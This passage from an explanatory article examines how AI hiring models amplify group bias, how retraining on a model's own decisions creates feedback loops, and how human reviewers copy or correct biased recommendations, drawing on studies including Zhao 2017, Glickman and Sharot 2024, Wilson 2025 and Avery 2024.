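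The ratio rises because a bell curve drops proportionally faster the further the cutoff is from its centre. All three results fail the four-fifths test, the first narrowly. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 12 to less than 1, so an employer that reported only the gap would seem to become fairer as it became more selective.

The same arithmetic applies to a recruiter's scores, but recruiters are less consistent than models. If a recruiter had the same bias and also made random errors as large as the spread within each group, the ratio for the top tenth would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7. A model averages out much of this randomness, as recommenders do when they pool many users' choices, so the group gap affects selection more.

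### When a model exaggerates its training data

Bias amplification means that the gap between groups is larger in a model's output than in the data it learned from. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured it in software that labels photographs. One model predicted the activity in a picture and whether a man or a woman was doing it. Women made up 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84 per cent in the model's predictions for new pictures. Among people serving food or drink, men's share fell from 40 to 12 per cent.

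Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender rose by 5 percentage points on average. For activities where that share was already above 70 per cent, it rose by about 7 points. But the model amplified the bias in only 46 per cent of the activities. In a second collection of pictures, used to study everyday objects, the average rise was 3.6 points.

A model can exaggerate in this way by making its best guess. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in half the pictures and impossible to see in the rest. The model gets the clear pictures right, so it answers "woman" for 66 per cent of them. It answers "woman" for every unclear picture, because that is the more likely answer. Overall, 83 per cent of its answers are "woman". The exaggeration comes from turning probabilities into firm answers, and the average would be correct if the model instead reported a 66 per cent chance of a woman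 for each unclear picture.

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's answers to bring each activity's gender balance close to that in the training pictures. This reduced the amplification by 40 to 48 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. In hiring, the same correction would bring a model's selections closer to the recruiters' past choices, including any bias in them.

Later research found no simple rule for when amplification occurs. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that large models can amplify a bias, but models with too few adjustable numbers or too strong a penalty on large weights can amplify it more. Models trained on very small or very large data sets seemed to amplify less. Amplification also changed greatly during training, so a developer who tests a model only once could miss it. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical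 account of how such design choices interact with unequal group sizes and label errors.

An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows that a model can enlarge a small bias in its training labels. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labelled sets "sad" 65 per cent of the time, which increased the bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

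The researchers then trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53 per cent "sad". In the first set, the labels were correct apart from this small bias, and the network's bias stayed at 3 points. In the second, the labels were otherwise random, and the network answered "sad" every time, because the labels contained no other pattern and the more common answer was right most often. Interview decisions and performance ratings also contain a lot of noise, so a model trained on them to make yes-or-no predictions could greatly enlarge a small bias.

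### Retraining on the model's own decisions

In a feedback loop, the gap between two groups changes with each round of retraining:

next gap = (1 − s) × human gap + s × m × present gap

The human gap is the gap in decisions people make without the model. The share of labels the model shapes is s, and the factor by which the model multiplies the gap in its training data is m, so an m of 1.2 makes that gap 20 per cent larger.

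Suppose the human gap is 4 percentage points, s is 0.5 and m is 1.2. If the first model learns only from human decisions, the present gap is also 4 points, and the next is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 4 = 4.4. The one after that is 4.64. The gap settles when another round no longer changes it. Writing g for both the present and the next gap gives:

g = (1 − s) × human gap + s × m × g

g = (1 − s) × human gap / (1 − s × m)

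Here g is 5 points. Each round multiplies the gap's distance from 5 by s × m, which is 0.6, so the gap gets steadily closer to 5. If s × m is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing until something outside the equation stops it, for instance when the company no longer hires anyone from the disadvantaged group.

| s | m | s × m | Gap after 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
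| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 5.0 points | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 9.4 points | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 14.4 points | Never |

A model that copies the gap in its data without enlarging it does not start a spiral. With an m of 1.2, however, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the level at which the gap settles. The size of the starting gap does not affect that level. With s at 0.5 and m at 1.2, a gap of 12 points would fall to 9.2, then 7.5, and eventually settle at 5. When s × m is above 1, even a gap that arose by chance would grow, much as language models came to favour some invented groups over others.

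In real loops, m can change from one round to the next. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes experiments that repeatedly trained image classifiers on data that included the models' own labels. The bias grew less when the first model was better calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities were closer to the true frequencies. In some runs with a model-labelled share of 50 per cent, the bias fell over time, possibly because calibration improved as the data set grew, which would lower m in the equation.

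In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues also found that a high initial bias fell. They gave a small Google language model 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's duties, and had it write new ones based on them. They repeated this for three generations, the last of which contained 6,250 instructions. By a measure based on embeddings, the lowest initial bias rose by 36 per cent, from 0.080 to 0.109, while the highest fell by 26 per cent, from 0.273 to 0.203.

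The researchers concluded that the bias moves towards a level set by the model, which they put at 0.11 to 0.13. This resembles what the equation predicts, but the highest bias was still far above that level after three generations. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, rose by 71 per cent when the bias started low and barely changed when it started high. The experiment shows that repeated use need not increase a bias, but the researchers never retrained the model, so they did not test what happens when a company retrains a model on its own decisions.

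### Reviewers who follow the advice

Many employers say that a person reviews the software's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. In the retraining equation, review lowers s only if reviewers sometimes decide differently from the model.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether biased AI recommendations influence whom people choose to interview, using 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men. Two were white, two were equally well qualified men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified man therefore had to choose more men from one group than from the other. Participants did the first round without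 advice and the next three with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set these in advance to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The severely biased recommendations included both men from one group and neither from the other.

For high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst, the results were:

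| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and followed its severe bias about 90 per cent of the time. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, they followed severe bias about 85 per cent of the time. Even participants who called the advice poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white men for high-status jobs.

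When the AI was severely biased, participants' choices moved between two-thirds and four-fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the AI's recommendations. If we treat that fraction as s, a company whose recruiters behaved this way would have an s of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, even though people made every decision. At an s of 0.8, the gap would never settle if m were 1.25 or more.

However, participants in the experiment had little reason to disagree with the AI. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following its advice did not mean choosing a worse one. Each participant also saw only one round at each level of bias, too few to reveal a pattern. Experienced recruiters might resist more if they could see that the AI had passed over a better candidate.

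### The effect of taking a bias test first

Half the participants took an implicit association test on race and status before screening the résumés, and half afterwards. The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, reported that bias was 13 per cent lower when the test came first.

The evidence for this is weaker than the summary suggests. Task order affected how strongly participants favoured white men for high-status jobs over low-status ones, but none of the comparisons between specific conditions was statistically significant. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs rose by about 13 per cent. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from a lower preference for Asian men in low-status jobs.

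The result also concerns stereotyped choices in general, including those made without advice, so it does not show that taking the test helped people resist a biased AI. Participants' test scores did not help predict their decisions either.

### Reviewers who correct the advice

People sometimes correct biased advice even when they do not recognise the bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) describes a German experiment in which 260 people reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants and could change them. About 60 per cent of those who saw biased scores said they had not noticed a bias, yet people changed biased scores more than unbiased ones. They could compare the scores with the applicants' qualifications, which gave them a reason to disagree. Wilson's participants had no such reason. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants' group were less likely to notice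 the bias.

The kind of model matters too. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online participants eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four that belonged to a particular occupation. Some participants had advice from a neural network, and others from a simpler model based on which words appeared in each biography. When the task was to find surgeons, the results were:

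| Who chose | Surgeons correctly identified | Rate for women minus rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61% | −6 points |
| People with the neural network | 68% | −3 points |
| People with the word-based model | 74% | −16 points |

The word-based model improved people's accuracy more than the neural network did, but it also left them with the same 16-point gap as the model had on its own. When its advice about surgeons was wrong, people followed it 81 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the simpler model more because its advice was easier to understand, but they did not test this explanation. An employer that compared the two models only on accuracy gains would have chosen the one that made its staff more biased.

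Professional recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, also departed from their recommender's list, and the gender gap was smallest when they used the list and then searched for themselves. Kaya and Bogers found that in these cases the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose at each step, from 0.73 among the CVs recruiters saw to 0.78 among those they opened and 0.85 among the people they contacted. The researchers suggest that closer attention made the choices fairer. The women may also have been better matches for the vacancies than the men who appeared beside them.

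Jobindex recruiters could add candidates of their own, while Wilson's participants had only five résumés to choose from. Jobindex also did not retrain its recommender during the study, so neither the recruiters' corrections nor any bias they had picked up from the model was fed back into it.

### When the model changes the reviewer

The retraining equation holds the human gap constant, but people can learn a bias from a model. In the second part of their experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 50 new participants to judge sets of faces. Participants gave their own answer, saw the biased network's answer and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed from their own, they changed theirs 33 per cent of the time.

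Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also changed. At the start they called 50 per cent of the sets sad. This rose to an average of 56 per cent over the six blocks with the network, and to 61 per cent in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

The network's answers were more biased than people's, and participants also gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the share of "sad" answers in the last block was only 55 per cent. In a separate task about moving dots, participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. An accurate algorithm made their judgements more accurate.

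Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with pictures of people. They asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, before and after seeing these images. The share who picked the white man rose from 32 to 38 per cent, but fell slightly in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

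The researchers did not retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so they observed only one cycle of the feedback loop. They also do not know how long the effect lasts. If it persists at work, the human gap would rise along with the model's, and recruiters would carry some of the software's bias into decisions they make without it.

### Advice that is fairer than the reviewer

AI advice can also reduce bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real job for a web developer and had 507 people in the US technology industry, most with hiring experience, score the applicants from 0 to 100. Evaluators who saw applicants' names gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6. The gap almost vanished among evaluators who did not see names. It was 1.1 points, small enough to be due to chance, among those who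 saw both the names and scores from a commercial AI tool.

The AI scores had no significant gender gap, averaging 32 for women and 30 for men. So these results do not contradict those of Wilson and colleagues, since people in both experiments moved towards the AI's advice. Only 8 per cent of the scores given by Avery's evaluators were within five points of the AI's, so the evaluators did not simply copy it.

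The evidence that AI scores closed the gap is strongest for the highest-rated applicants. The difference between the average gaps with and without AI scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but the difference at the 90th percentile is less likely to be (p = 0.02). The original bias was also greatest at that level. Without AI scores, men were 7.7 percentage points more likely than women to be in the top tenth. If evaluators had marked every woman down equally, the average gap of 0.15 standard deviations would have produced a difference of only about 2.6 points.

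The software also affected who applied. Telling applicants that an AI would assess them, rather than a human, raised the share of women who finished the application from 52 to 69 per cent and lowered the share of men who did so from 60 to 48 per cent. Avery and colleagues estimated that the AI would need a bias of about 25 per cent against women before using it left fewer women among the top candidates than using no AI. The estimate assumes that evaluators would trust a biased tool as much as a fair one.

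A later experiment in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared recruiters with a commercial AI tool on the same interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores also predicted applicants' employment a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. Other employers' biases could have affected who had a job by then. But if the AI's scores are more accurate, a recruiter who overrules them may make the selection less fair and less accurate.

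### What human review can protect against

Human review is an unreliable safeguard. It works best when the reviewer has enough time and has information that could show the model is wrong, such as qualifications that do not match a score. A reviewer who has only a ranked list and a few similar résumés has little basis for disagreeing.

Even an attentive reviewer cannot see a moderate bias in a single decision. If fair advice would favour white candidates in half of all shortlists and a biased model favours them in 74 per cent, a reviewer would need to keep count over about 30 shortlists for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The company can detect it more easily by comparing the groups' selection rates for each job before and after review. This would also show whether the reviewers are reducing the model's bias or adding to it.

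Asking recruiters to write down their own judgement before they see the model's score may stop them from copying it. However, Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased over time even though they always answered first.

To keep the model's bias out of the next round of training, a company could record whether the recruiter had seen a score before each decision, and retrain only on decisions made without one. It would need to hide the scores for a random sample of applications, because applications that lacked a score for other reasons might be unusual. This would bring s in the equation close to zero, but recruiters who had used the software for years might still carry some of its bias into these decisions. Comparing them with recruiters who had never used the software would help show how much of the bias they had absorbed.
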